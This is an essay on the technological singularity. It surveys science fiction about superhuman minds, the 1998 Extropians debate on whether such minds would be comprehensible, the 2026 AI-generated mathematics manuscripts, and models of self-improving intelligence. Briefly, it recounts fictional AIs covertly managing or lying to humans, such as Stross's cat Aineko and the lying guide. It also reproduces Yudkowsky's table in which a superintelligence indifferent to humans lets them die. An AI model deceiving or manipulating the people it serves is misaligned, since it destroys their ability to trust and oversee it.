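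Vinge told Gizmodo that the zones aren't about the real singularity, adding, "I think in reality we're all in the Slow Zone". Taken literally, this would contradict his forecast of superhuman minds, which can't exist in the Slow Zone. He more likely meant that the real Galaxy has no region where the laws of physics allow more than they do here.

### Stopping short

In Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names*, two people rise above the human level for a short time and then return to it. The story's hackers connect their brains to a worldwide network that they experience as a land of castles, swamps and magic. They call themselves warlocks and hide their legal names, which they call true names, because anyone who learns one can send the police to its owner's house. Government agents catch one warlock, Roger Pollack, and force him to hunt for a figure called the Mailman, who seems to be taking over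 computers everywhere.

Pollack and an ally, Erythrina, fight the Mailman by seizing more and more of the world's computing power. At the height of the battle they can watch almost everything that happens on Earth at once. Vinge briefly describes this as an enormous expansion of their senses and attention. Then they win and hand the power back.

The Mailman inspires awe for most of *True Names*. It answers messages only after long delays, and its opponents wonder whether it could be an alien intelligence far away in space. It is actually a neglected government program that is growing into a mind, and the delays hide that its hardware is too weak to imitate a person in real time. Vinge raised the same possibility in his 1993 paper, suggesting that people might get a human-equivalent mind out of inadequate computers if they accepted one that was "literally slow", though he called the idea far-fetched.

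In the novella, intelligence amplification works and superhumanity depends largely on resources, so a person can gain it and then give it up. Erythrina turns out to be an old woman who is gradually copying herself into the network so that something of her will remain after she dies. Vinge ends the story just before anything permanent happens.

The SF Encyclopedia lists other works that build toward the takeoff without reaching it, including David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005). This trick probably takes the least effort, because the author only has to describe people worrying about what comes next, but readers who wanted to find out may reasonably feel cheated.

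### Watching from outside

Greg Bear's "Blood Music" follows a transition to superhuman intelligence through to its end, without a superhuman computer. Analog published the story in June 1983, and Bear expanded it into a novel two years later. A researcher named Vergil Ulam alters his own white blood cells so that they can learn. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to get them out of the laboratory. The cells become collectively intelligent. They improve his eyesight and his health, and then start to rebuild him to suit themselves.

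A doctor friend of Ulam's narrates the short story. He is a good choice because a doctor can report symptoms accurately without understanding their cause. The reader sees what billions of thinking cells do to a man's skin and bones and, before long, to the doctor, but never learns what the cells are like from within. In the novel the cells spread across North America, and Bear needs people whom they leave alone. One is Suzy McKenzie, a young woman regarded as slow, who wanders through a transformed New York trying to work out where her family has gone. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Poul Anderson had used a similar witness in *Brain Wave* (1954), in which everybody on Earth becomes far more intelligent. A character who has always found other people hard to keep up with is used to living among quicker minds, as the reader is about to do.

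In his 2003 notes, Vinge used "Blood Music" as his example of a hard takeoff, which he thought would take "just a few hundred hours" (300 hours is less than two weeks). Nobody in Bear's story has time to plan anything. The speed also helps Bear tell the story, because a witness who can't affect events only has to survive and watch.

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) spreads the same job over three generations of one family. It starts in Amsterdam, where Manfred Macx, who lives "fifteen minutes into everyone else's future", makes a living by giving away ideas. A courier brings him a disposable phone, and the caller is a machine that claims to work for the KGB, says it learned English from children's television, and wants to defect. By the sixth of the nine chapters, set in the 2050s, a consortium of energy brokers has broken up Mercury, and a software copy of Manfred's daughter Amber is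 far from home inside an abandoned alien computer.

Stross uses two voices to cover this distance. The scenes stay with the family, who bicker, fall in love and worry about money. Between scenes he inserts bulletins, in the style of a very sarcastic newsreader, that report what the family could not see. A million billion fist-sized computers orbit the Sun inside the old orbit of Mercury. Some of the uploaded minds have barely left the year 2049, while others are in their thousandth millennium by their own count. To live through a million years in a decade, a mind would have to run about 100,000 times faster than ours, which the bulletins convey with a number so that no character has to act it out.

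The computer that traps Amber is part of a Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. A civilization builds one by taking apart all its planets and turning them into shells of tiny computers around its star. The innermost shell is near the melting point of iron, and each shell further out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Amber's father estimated that our own solar system, rebuilt this way, could hold about a hundred billion times as many people as Earth, living in simulations.

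When Amber looks around this wonder, she feels cheated. She would need to be "vaster than human" merely to count the digits in the numbers involved, but "there's nothing fundamentally incomprehensible about it". The builders have gone, leaving only self-owning corporations and parasites, which are sophisticated but greedy in familiar ways. A guide tells her that humanity is extinct and was badly designed anyway, with "poorly optimized circuitry". The guide is lying, and Amber finds out only because her cat tells her. Stross thus shows his characters what superhuman minds built only after those minds have left, as Vinge did on a smaller scale with his empty Earth.

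The cat, Aineko, is the closest the book comes to putting a superhuman mind in the foreground. It began as a robot pet, and Stross describes it, using Vinge's term, as weakly superhuman. It lies in the sun, washes its paws and makes wisecracks. The family gradually discovers how thoroughly Aineko has been managing them. In the early chapters, readers tend to make the same mistake as the family and treat the cat as comic relief.

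Amber's crew also work out why the sky is silent. Bandwidth is scarce in the brain, and anyone who moves far away needs ages to "catch up on the gossip", so the minds stay at home. One crew member adds that they grew too big and complex to travel, and that an overspecialised organism stuck in one niche usually dies out. The brain's main structure is half a light-hour across. To a mind running 100,000 times faster than ours, a message across it would seem to take nearly six years, and a message to Earth, sixteen light years away by the cat's estimate, would seem to take 1.6 million years.

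This explains why nobody visits, but not why nobody sees them. In one of his bulletins, Stross remarks that the cloud of computers around our Sun will be visible to the telescopes of any species able to recognise it. A galaxy full of such brains would be quiet but quite easy to notice. Stross was writing a novel, though, and a few pages later the story has moved on to his characters' attempt to sell a fake civilization to a bankrupt company.

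### Going through it with one person

Marc Stiegler's witness goes through the singularity willingly, unlike those of Bear and Stross, who are left behind or dragged along. His 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", which credits the singularity to "Vernor and Vinge", opens with a 25-year-old woman who works with trees near Mount Rainier and a man named Jack who works with computers. She can't see why he is interested in her. Feedbagel's *The Gentle Seduction*, a page about the story, quotes her comparison of the two: "He was so smart; she was so ... normal."

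In Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*, Jack describes the future to a 25-year-old woman, who finds most of it repellent. The technologies then arrive one at a time, and Leveau-Vallier (2016) lists headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality among them. Each one worries her until she tries it, and Stiegler repeats the line "And then, it just didn't seem to matter" as a refrain. The line first sounds like common sense about a minor treatment, but by the end it comes from someone her 25-year-old self would not have recognised, and the reader has accepted every step of the change.

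The method suits a soft takeoff and would fail with a hard one, because it needs a long series of small changes that people can choose separately, each with a benefit they already want. It also needs the woman to remain one person throughout, and Vinge was less sure that she would. He argued that a mind that never grows can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape than a person. In *Technological singularity*, he asked whether the much greater mind it would have to become would feel any kinship with the original. Stiegler's refrain is one possible answer. It is comforting if you think the woman stopped worrying because her worries were mistaken, but less so if you think the treatment changed who was doing the worrying. Only she could say which is true, and she is no longer a neutral judge by then.

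### Writing from inside

Campbell said that nobody could write the story Vinge had sent him. Ted Chiang came close in "Understand", a 1991 novelette narrated by a superhuman mind. The narrator, Leon Greco, suffers severe brain damage after nearly drowning under ice, and his doctors give him an experimental hormone that regrows neurons. It restores him and then makes him more intelligent than he was before the accident. He takes further doses, escapes from the government agents who want to use him, and devotes himself to developing his own mind.

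Chiang had a model in Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), in which an operation turns a man with an intellectual disability into a genius and then wears off. Keyes showed the change through the man's own reports, whose spelling and grammar improve as he does. Keyes's hero stays within the range of human genius, where an educated author can follow him, but Greco goes beyond it.

Chiang handles this by having Greco describe the results of his thinking and how it feels, but almost none of its content. Greco decides that ordinary languages are inadequate and designs a new one, which the reader never sees. He reads other people's intentions from tiny physical signs and controls processes in his own body that nobody else can sense in theirs. He says that he perceives patterns joining whole fields of knowledge, and the reader has to take his word for it, much as someone who can't read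 music has to trust a musician who calls a score beautiful. The prose remains clear because Greco is in effect translating his thoughts into ordinary language.

The plot is easy to follow because a second patient, Reynolds, has become equally intelligent. Reynolds wants to save the world, and Greco cares only about understanding and beauty, so each is in the other's way. They fight by planting triggers in each other's minds, and Reynolds wins with a single word that destroys Greco at the moment he understands it. The superb ending depends on two motives that any reader can understand. Chiang could write the story because he assumed that a vastly greater mind would still want something recognisable. If Vinge is right that the goals change beyond recognition, Campbell's verdict is still correct.

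### Living among the leftovers

Nine years later Chiang took the opposite approach and wrote a story without characters. "Catching crumbs from the table", a single page published in Nature on 1 June 2000, is written as an editorial from a future scientific journal. Chiang (2000) begins with the news that nobody has submitted a report of original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do all the science. They publish by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains can't receive, and journals for humans print second-hand translations that baffle even the most brilliant readers.

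Human scientists have therefore turned to interpretation, and the editorial surveys their methods with professional calm:

- Some study metahuman texts and have confirmed the meaning of a few papers that are ten years old.
- Some take metahuman appliances apart to learn what principles they work on, with no hope of manufacturing a rival product.
- Some observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. One target is a giant collider under the Gobi Desert, which they study with a portable neutrino detector that metahumans also made and that they don't understand either.

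Critics in the story compare this work to Native Americans researching bronze when European steel tools were readily available. The fictional editor replies that humans aren't competing with metahumans or in danger of extinction, and that they may find uses that metahumans overlook. He hopes someone will find a therapy that upgrades an adult mind gradually, roughly what happens to Stiegler's heroine, but none exists. The gene treatment works only on an embryo whose brain has not begun to form, so parents who choose it must either let the child join metahuman culture and "watch him or her grow incomprehensible to them" or withhold that contact and cripple the child. Very few parents now choose the treatment.

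Chiang gives that dilemma one sentence, the saddest in the story. He contrasts the facts with the editor's tone, which stays cheerful and institutional throughout. The editor ends by urging readers not to feel intimidated, since humans invented the technologies that made metahumans possible and "they were no smarter than we". This is true, and it uses I. J. Good's point about the last invention that people need ever make as encouragement.

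The story depends on a very mild transition, in which the metahumans are benign or at least indifferent, the economy provides plenty for everyone, and ordinary people keep their journals. Stross imagined rougher treatment of humans in *Singularity Sky* (2003), in which a superhuman mind called the Eschaton has scattered human colonies across a thousand parsecs and three thousand years, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House. The action begins four centuries later, when an information plague attacks a colony that has rejected all but basic technology, and the Eschaton watches over everything. Its main demand, backed by a penalty, is that nobody use time travel to interfere with its own past. Readers can understand that demand even if they can't imagine the Eschaton's thoughts.

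### Forbidding it

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after a religious war, the Butlerian Jihad, in which people destroyed all thinking machines and made it a commandment never to build another. The SF Encyclopedia traces the name to Samuel Butler, who imagined machines overtaking people in *Erewhon* (1872). Because the machines are gone, Herbert can write about an interstellar empire of dukes, duels and desert tribes without explaining why computers don't run it.

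The ban has to hold on every inhabited planet for ten thousand years, despite the competition that Vinge thought would defeat any ban. Herbert makes it a religious taboo, backed by centuries of horror that even the people who might profit from breaking it share. Such a taboo is at least more durable than a treaty, but because the war happened long before the novel begins, Herbert can simply declare that the taboo worked.

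Herbert's use of the ban is cleverer than the ban itself. It forbids artificial minds but not intelligence amplification, so the people of *Dune* have trained human beings to replace computers. Mentats do the calculation, and navigators use a powerful drug to find safe paths between the stars. A religious order has bred people for thousands of years to produce a superhuman man. It gets one, Paul Atreides, who can see possible futures, and Herbert then has to portray a superhuman mind, a problem the Jihad had seemed to spare him. He solves it as Vinge did in *True Names*, by making the power a kind of overwhelming perception, and he keeps Paul's grief and ambition human.

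Herbert treated the matter as comedy in another series, in which a Bureau of Sabotage exists to slow a government that computers have made dangerously efficient.

### Writers who refuse the premise

The Australian novelist Greg Egan uses none of these tricks, because he thinks that any mind capable of general reasoning can, with enough time and patience, understand whatever another mind understands. His novel *Diaspora* (1997) opens with the birth of an artificial mind inside a computer. Egan describes its construction stage by stage, until the new mind realises that one of the figures it has been observing is itself. Its fellow citizens think hundreds of times faster than flesh-and-blood people and go on to explore universes with extra dimensions. Egan always explains the physics, though a reader may have to go over it twice. He satirises the opposing view in *Zendegi* (2010), through a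 project to bootstrap a benign superintelligence.

Other writers objected that the whole subject was a distraction. In 2004 the novelist Geoff Ryman and participants in the Clarion writers' workshop produced the Mundane Manifesto, which asked science-fiction writers to give up faster-than-light travel, visiting aliens, time travel and parallel worlds. They thought these were too improbable to deserve so much attention, and that dreams of escaping to other planets encouraged people to be careless with Earth. They wanted stories set on Earth in the near future and based on existing science. Their complaint applies equally to stories in which a superhuman mind arrives in thirty years and makes present troubles irrelevant.

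The Mundane writers thought honest writers should set their fiction only in the near future, the one period that Vinge thought an honest writer could no longer describe. In 2026, a Mundane novelist who believed what the leading AI companies said about the near future would have some difficulty writing about it, because it would include minds that Vinge thought were beyond a writer's ability to describe.

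Two novels from 2025 show how writers have responded now that talking machines are common in homes. Ray Nayler's *Where the Axe Is Buried* imagines a Western Europe governed by artificial prime ministers, next to an authoritarian state whose president stays in power by repeatedly moving his mind into a new body. Nayler tells the story through dissidents, scientists and officials, who feel the effects of an artificial mind going wrong long before they know what it is doing. He too shows the machine from the outside, but his witnesses have far more in common with a present-day civil servant than with Amber Macx. Nnedi Okorafor's *Death of the Author* follows a Nigerian American woman who becomes famous for a novel about robots in a world without people. Okorafor includes chapters of that novel, and her ending raises the possibility that a machine wrote the woman's story, which reverses Vinge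 and Campbell's worry about whether a human could write a machine's.

### A witness of human size

Vinge told Blaschke that hard-science-fiction writers often introduce something to keep the background intelligible. In their stories, superhuman minds haven't arrived, are "forcibly held offstage", or are constrained in some other way, so that the author can still write about "human-size characters". A policeman, a librarian, a doctor, a quarrelsome family, a woman who likes trees and the editor of a declining journal all serve as such characters. Greco seems to be an exception, but Chiang had to give him human wishes and a talent for translation before he could fill the same role.

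Readers can grasp something superhuman only by comparing it with a character on their own scale. A population equal to that of a hundred billion Earths means little until Amber sees it and feels let down. Relying on such a witness also limits which transitions a novelist can write about. The witness has to survive, stay recognisable and be close enough to see what happens, and the superhuman minds have to leave that person somewhere to exist. It would be very hard to write a novel about a transition that killed everyone in an afternoon, or that turned everyone at once into beings with no interest in describing it, however likely such a transition was.

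## Would minds beyond the transition be incomprehensible to us?

When Vinge called the world after the singularity "unknowable", he could have meant any of three things:

1. We could not predict what a superhuman mind would do.
2. We could not understand what it had done, even after someone explained it.
3. We could say nothing useful about the world it made.

Chess shows that these are separate claims. As Yudkowsky said of Deep Blue, you would have to play as well as the program to predict its next move. But you need hardly any chess to predict that it will beat you. Chess players have a formula for this, in which a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

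1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points. A lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent, and a lead of 800 gives 99 per cent. The best programs are now hundreds of points stronger than any human, so a spectator who barely knows the rules can forecast the result of a match without being able to name one of the winning moves.

Commentators can also usually explain a chess program's strange move after the game by trying the natural replies and finding where each one fails. But computers have worked backwards from checkmate in some endgames and found wins that take more than 500 moves, in which grandmasters can see no plan.

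A superhuman mind would be harder to forecast than a chess program, though. We know that a chess program will try to win because people built it to, and a game has only three possible results. A superhuman mind might have goals that nobody knows, and nobody has a list of the possible outcomes in its world.

### The exchange of September 1998

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson asked to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, though I. J. Good did not, and Vinge replied to each of them. Anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, from 6 to 20 September 1998.

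Hanson later selected fifteen of the posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). In one of them, the programmer Hal Finney examined the popular comparison in which a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so it means little to say that they don't understand us. But they have a built-in model of the world, which lets a butterfly find flowers and avoid predators. Finney thought that this model works rather well on humans for the few things it covers. Butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, which is useful because some people try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived around humans. By the same comparison, we might understand almost nothing of a posthuman's thoughts and still draw some simple, correct conclusions about its behaviour.

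This is a good answer to the claim that we could say nothing about superhuman minds, but it isn't very reassuring. A butterfly's instinct to flee doesn't help it when a farmer ploughs up the meadow. That instinct also evolved through the deaths of a great many insects, whereas people would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time.

Finney had first posted the argument in July, and Hanson (1998) replied then that he found it more disturbing that people have little use for ants and usually kill them when they can. He attributed this to our inability to make deals with them. Ants could clear the dust from a chalked area, and we would love them if we could offer them a cup of syrup to do it, but we have no way to ask. Humans can take instructions of almost any kind, so Hanson thought that if posthumans found us useless, it would be because we couldn't do what they wanted or because something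 else did it more cheaply. On this view, we could live alongside posthumans without understanding them, as long as they could explain a job to us and we could do it at a competitive price, which seems the harder condition to meet.

In reply to Finney, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that our fate depends on three things: whether a superintelligence still needs energy and atoms, whether it values humans, and, if it does, whether it would upgrade them by force.

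| Its motives | What happens to humans |
|---|---|
| Needs resources, doesn't value humans | They die |
| Needs resources, values humans | They become superhuman or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient |
| Values humans, would upgrade them by force | They become superhuman |
| Values humans, wouldn't force them | They stay as they are until they "grow up" |
| Neither needs resources nor values humans | It probably gives them all the capacity they want, or leaves them alone |

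He added that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and the arguments changed every month. The table is still useful because it shows which facts about the mind would matter most to us, and none of these facts requires us to follow the mind's thoughts.

Hanson wanted to go further and apply ordinary social science. If many superhuman minds compete, those best at gathering resources and copying themselves will come to outnumber the rest, whatever they think about. Economists can analyze that process, but it requires competition. Nick Bostrom also expected economic reasoning to apply to competing minds, but he suspected that there might be only one mind.

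Some people on the list thought the effort was hopeless. One compared us to children trying to fathom adults and concluded that we could make no meaningful statements. Hanson drew the opposite conclusion, since children work full time at understanding adults and nearly all of them succeed. Humanity has barely tried to understand posthumans, so he expected that we would understand them better if we tried harder. This is too optimistic, because children's brains are still growing and adults work hard to teach them. His reply to John Clark was stronger. Clark had excused sloppiness about the social future by saying that nobody knows much about social science. Hanson pointed out that Clark had himself forecast a 20-year stretch in which the world would change beyond recognition, and had offered no analysis to support it.

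By 7 September Hanson had mostly stopped arguing about knowability. He wrote that Vinge had persuaded him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, and that it was hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the real disagreement was over timing.

In his first reply to the list, on 16 September, Vinge said that his claim did not restrict what the posthuman world might be like, and that he enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. This left Hanson very little to attack, and he gave up ("O.K. Uncle"). As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

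Three days later, in a second reply, Vinge responded to Michael Lorrey, who had argued that the singularity is really a horizon, which moves away as people become more intelligent and can see further. Vinge agreed that it would look that way to someone who became superhuman. He still preferred "singularity", partly because the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. He also doubted that someone who became superhuman would still be the same person. You can describe a child as an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but the change is so large that the description doesn't seem appropriate. Vinge's claim of incomprehensibility is therefore about people who stay as they are, and becoming superhuman may not let those people find out what they were missing.

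Lorrey had also remarked that some people alive in 1998 must find internet culture superhumanly incomprehensible. The novelist Damien Broderick replied sarcastically that this must be why they used such worshipful terms as "geek" and "nerd". His objection was fair, because failing to understand someone doesn't show that they are more intelligent than you.

Damien Sullivan thought that the singularity had already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, he wrote, and a chief executive's decisions rest on more information processing than any one human could do. Companies are in that sense superhuman minds, and people live with them. But engineers each understand some parts of the 747 and can explain them to each other, whereas a machine might design an aircraft in which nobody understood any of the parts.

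Mitchell Porter closed the discussion by joking that he had tossed a coin to settle every open question and could now confirm that superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible.

### Only time and memory

Sullivan also made a more ambitious argument, writing in a July 1998 post that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". The argument goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 modelled his abstract computing machine on a person calculating by fixed rules with pencil and paper. Turing proved that one such machine, given the right instructions, can do whatever any other can. A person with enough paper can follow those instructions too. So if a superhuman mind is a computation, a person could in principle work through everything it does, and would lack only time and memory, as an old computer does compared with a new one.

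The best-known argument that we could understand minds beyond the transition comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Greg Egan has defended much the same view in interviews.

Time is a serious limitation, though. Suppose the mind performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a human brain. A clerk who did one operation a second and never slept would need about 32 million years to work through one second of its thinking.

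The clerk might not understand it even then. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book but doesn't know a word of the language. The clerk could likewise work through every step of a mind's discovery of a cure for cancer without learning what it had discovered. Defenders of universality therefore need a stronger claim, that whatever such a mind understands has an explanation short enough for people to follow. This is often true of today's machines. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but a commentator could explain one of its sacrifices in a paragraph.

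An explanation can be too long for one person to work through in a lifetime. If a mathematician can absorb five pages of very hard argument a day, 250 days a year, she will get through 50,000 pages in a 40-year career. An explanation of a million pages would take twenty careers. Hanson answers that humanity as a whole doesn't have an individual's limits, so twenty people could divide the work. But each of them would have to take about 95 per cent of it on trust from the other nineteen.

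The length of an explanation also depends on the ideas you start with. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that some theorems with enormously long proofs in one formal system have short proofs in a stronger one. This partly supports Deutsch, because people can learn new ideas that make an impossibly long argument manageable. But whatever ideas we have learned, there will still be theorems whose shortest proofs are far too long to read.

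Vinge admitted in 1998 that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels, at least in general terms. He had come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human, and would make decisions using extraordinarily good intuition. Such a creature could talk to us easily but might be unable to explain its best ideas, because the process that produced them would be as hidden from it as the workings of our intuition are from us.

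### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) counts 372 open problems among them. Many came with proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Once someone has translated the theorem and its proof into a formal language, Lean verifies that each step follows logically from earlier ones. If every step does, the theorem is true as stated, even if nobody has understood the proof. People only have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

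Mathematicians have relied on computers in proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had a machine check well over a thousand cases to prove that four colours are enough for any map. But people devised that proof and understood its plan. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release from August 2026, describes a different division of labour, in which the model generated the arguments and the company helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs.

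Mathematicians had already struggled with one such argument in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard, of Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, of Brown University, said the paper "is not written for humans" but could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

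Even here, mathematicians could forecast the result without knowing the proof, as a chess spectator can forecast the winner without knowing the moves. Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed this would be the next of the great prize problems to be solved.

Mathematicians' verdicts on the October papers vary widely. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Another mathematician looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and told Information Age that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

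The unreadable papers may be badly written or wrong, rather than an early sign of minds beyond our understanding, and there is plenty of evidence of both faults. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers found nonsensical explanations and formulas, along with results that other people had already proved. OpenAI has retracted some papers and corrected others. Only about 300 of the more than 400 results had formal proofs, so mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them.

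Navier–Stokes is also a poor example of alien thought, because mathematicians were close to solving it themselves. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, part of the argument came from humans.

The number of manuscripts may be a bigger problem than their depth. If an expert needs a month for each one, one person would take 60 years to read all 722, and a hundred people would take about seven months. That is feasible if a hundred qualified people exist and are willing. But if the next model produces ten times as many papers, and the one after that a hundred times as many, mathematicians will fall further behind even if they can understand each paper. Vinge could then be right that people can no longer follow the course of progress, even though Deutsch was right about what people can understand.

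More than two dozen Fields Medal winners objected in September that the companies' race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Most mathematicians mainly want to understand why a theorem is true, which Lean doesn't explain, though a physicist or engineer may need to know only that it is true.

### What would settle it

The rewriting that Gómez-Serrano called for would make a good test of Vinge's claim about understanding. Suppose mathematicians, with any help AI can give, rewrite the proof so that a graduate student can learn it. They could then give the student a related problem that the paper doesn't cover. If she can solve it with the new method, she has understood the idea, and the original proof was merely hard to read. A few dozen successes with proofs that owed little to earlier human work would be strong evidence against Vinge's claim.

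Failure to understand a proof would be much harder to interpret than success. People might fail for fifty years to shorten a proof that Lean has checked, and someone could still find the missing idea the next year. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that beyond a certain level of complexity, a formal system can't prove that any particular object has no shorter description. So even though we can show that people have understood something, we may never be able to prove that an idea will always be beyond them.

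Hanson had made a similar point in July 1998, when a member of the list said that nobody could reasonably assign probabilities to a superintelligence's actions. Hanson replied that the man probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. The man answered that he could look that up or ask an expert. It was a good answer, since there are no experts on superintelligence to ask, but it shows only that nobody has a method for assigning those probabilities yet.

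Mathematics is also the easiest case, because a small program can check a formal proof. We would have no such check for a superhuman mind's plan for running an economy, so we would have to decide whether to trust the plan as well as whether we understood it.

Forecasters can still say something about the world after a transition, because physics rules some things out. In 1998 Michael Nielsen listed several limits he expected to hold for any mind, such as the speed of light and the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state. Vinge granted that Nielsen had found clear but unattainable goals, which contradicts the speech in *Marooned in Realtime*.

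Forecasters could predict much more from a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom argued that it would arrange the world to suit its values, so if we knew those values, we could predict the general result without knowing how it would get there. He imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. We couldn't design its machines or guess its methods, but we would have a fair idea of what to expect. But we would need to know its goals in advance, and its builders might be mistaken about them.

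Forecasts of particular inventions or of daily life in 2080 would be worth very little after such a transition, but predicting who will control resources, and whether that party cares about people, doesn't depend on understanding everything it thinks. Bostrom pointed out that if even these predictions were impossible, nobody would have reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could predict what their efforts would achieve. In practice, Vinge didn't believe they were impossible either. He wrote that speculating about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff is soft.

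## Does self-improving intelligence speed up or run down?

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open how much better each machine would be than its designer, and how long the design would take. Self-improvement speeds up if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, but it slows down if the problems get harder faster than the machines get better at solving them.

### One equation, three futures

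The simplest model of the loop is a single equation:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

In the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ, A is the capability of the best AI system, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how much existing capability speeds up further progress. If you double A, progress becomes 2ᵖ times as fast. When p is 1, that is twice as fast. When p is 0.5, it is only about 1.4 times as fast, because the remaining problems have become harder. When p is 1.5, it is about 2.8 times as fast.

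Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

| After | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

In the last column, A = 1/(1 − t/4)². The denominator reaches zero after four years, so A becomes infinite in a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. Starting from A = 1, any p above 1 produces one after 1/(k(p − 1)) years, so halving k delays it from year four to year eight but doesn't prevent it. With exponential growth, shown in the middle column, A is finite at every point in time.

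The threshold at p = 1 is less dramatic than it sounds. Over ten years with the same k, capability rises 58-fold if p is 0.9, 148-fold if p is 1, and about a thousandfold if p is 1.1. Of these three cases, only p = 1.1 leads to infinite capability in a finite time, and that takes another ten years.

### Infinity is a bit high

The best-known version of the runaway is a series of shrinking intervals. Chalmers quotes it from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once the researchers are programs, they work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next two years' work takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, with infinitely many doublings in that time. This is the equation with p = 2, because each doubling takes half as long as the last.

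Chalmers traces the argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who used a pair of equations instead of a series. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists to which somebody keeps adding artificial members by buying computers. Its size, c, starts at 1 and grows at the rate Rx, where R is yearly spending and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The percentage growth rate of x is in turn proportional to c, since more researchers find improvements faster. Combining the two gives

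dc/dt = g(c² − 1)/2 + R,

where g is a constant, chosen so that the original community alone would double x every four years. Once c is large, the c² term swamps the others, so this model also has p = 2.

If R is 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has, and c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. This takes 11 years with a tenth of the spending and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

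Solomonoff didn't believe the infinity would occur. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he thought the part most likely to fail was the continued fall in the cost of computing, which had so far required a radically new technology each time the old one reached its limits. He still expected the artificial community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. To illustrate this, he suggested imagining that relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission, lasers and computers had all arrived in a single year.

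The model has to fail before its date. In Yudkowsky's series, the eleventh doubling would take 17 hours and the twenty-first would take a minute, and nobody can design, manufacture and install a new processor in a minute. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) recalls that researchers in 1960 fitted this kind of curve to world population and found that it became infinite in 2026. The curve had matched past growth quite well, and population reached 4 billion by 1975, but then growth slowed. A little over 8 billion people were alive at the start of 2026.

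So a finite-time singularity in the equation means that p will fall before the date of the singularity. Whether the loop counts as an intelligence explosion depends on how much capability grows before it breaks down. A hundredfold gain would count by any reasonable standard, but a gain of a fifth hardly would.

### Does a better mind design a proportionately better one?

Chalmers identified the assumption on which the argument most depends and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

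He thinks the thesis is plausible because a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise ability by more than another 10 per cent. As an example, he says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns will stay high through dozens of generations. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms are fair, and the Turing example is weak evidence.

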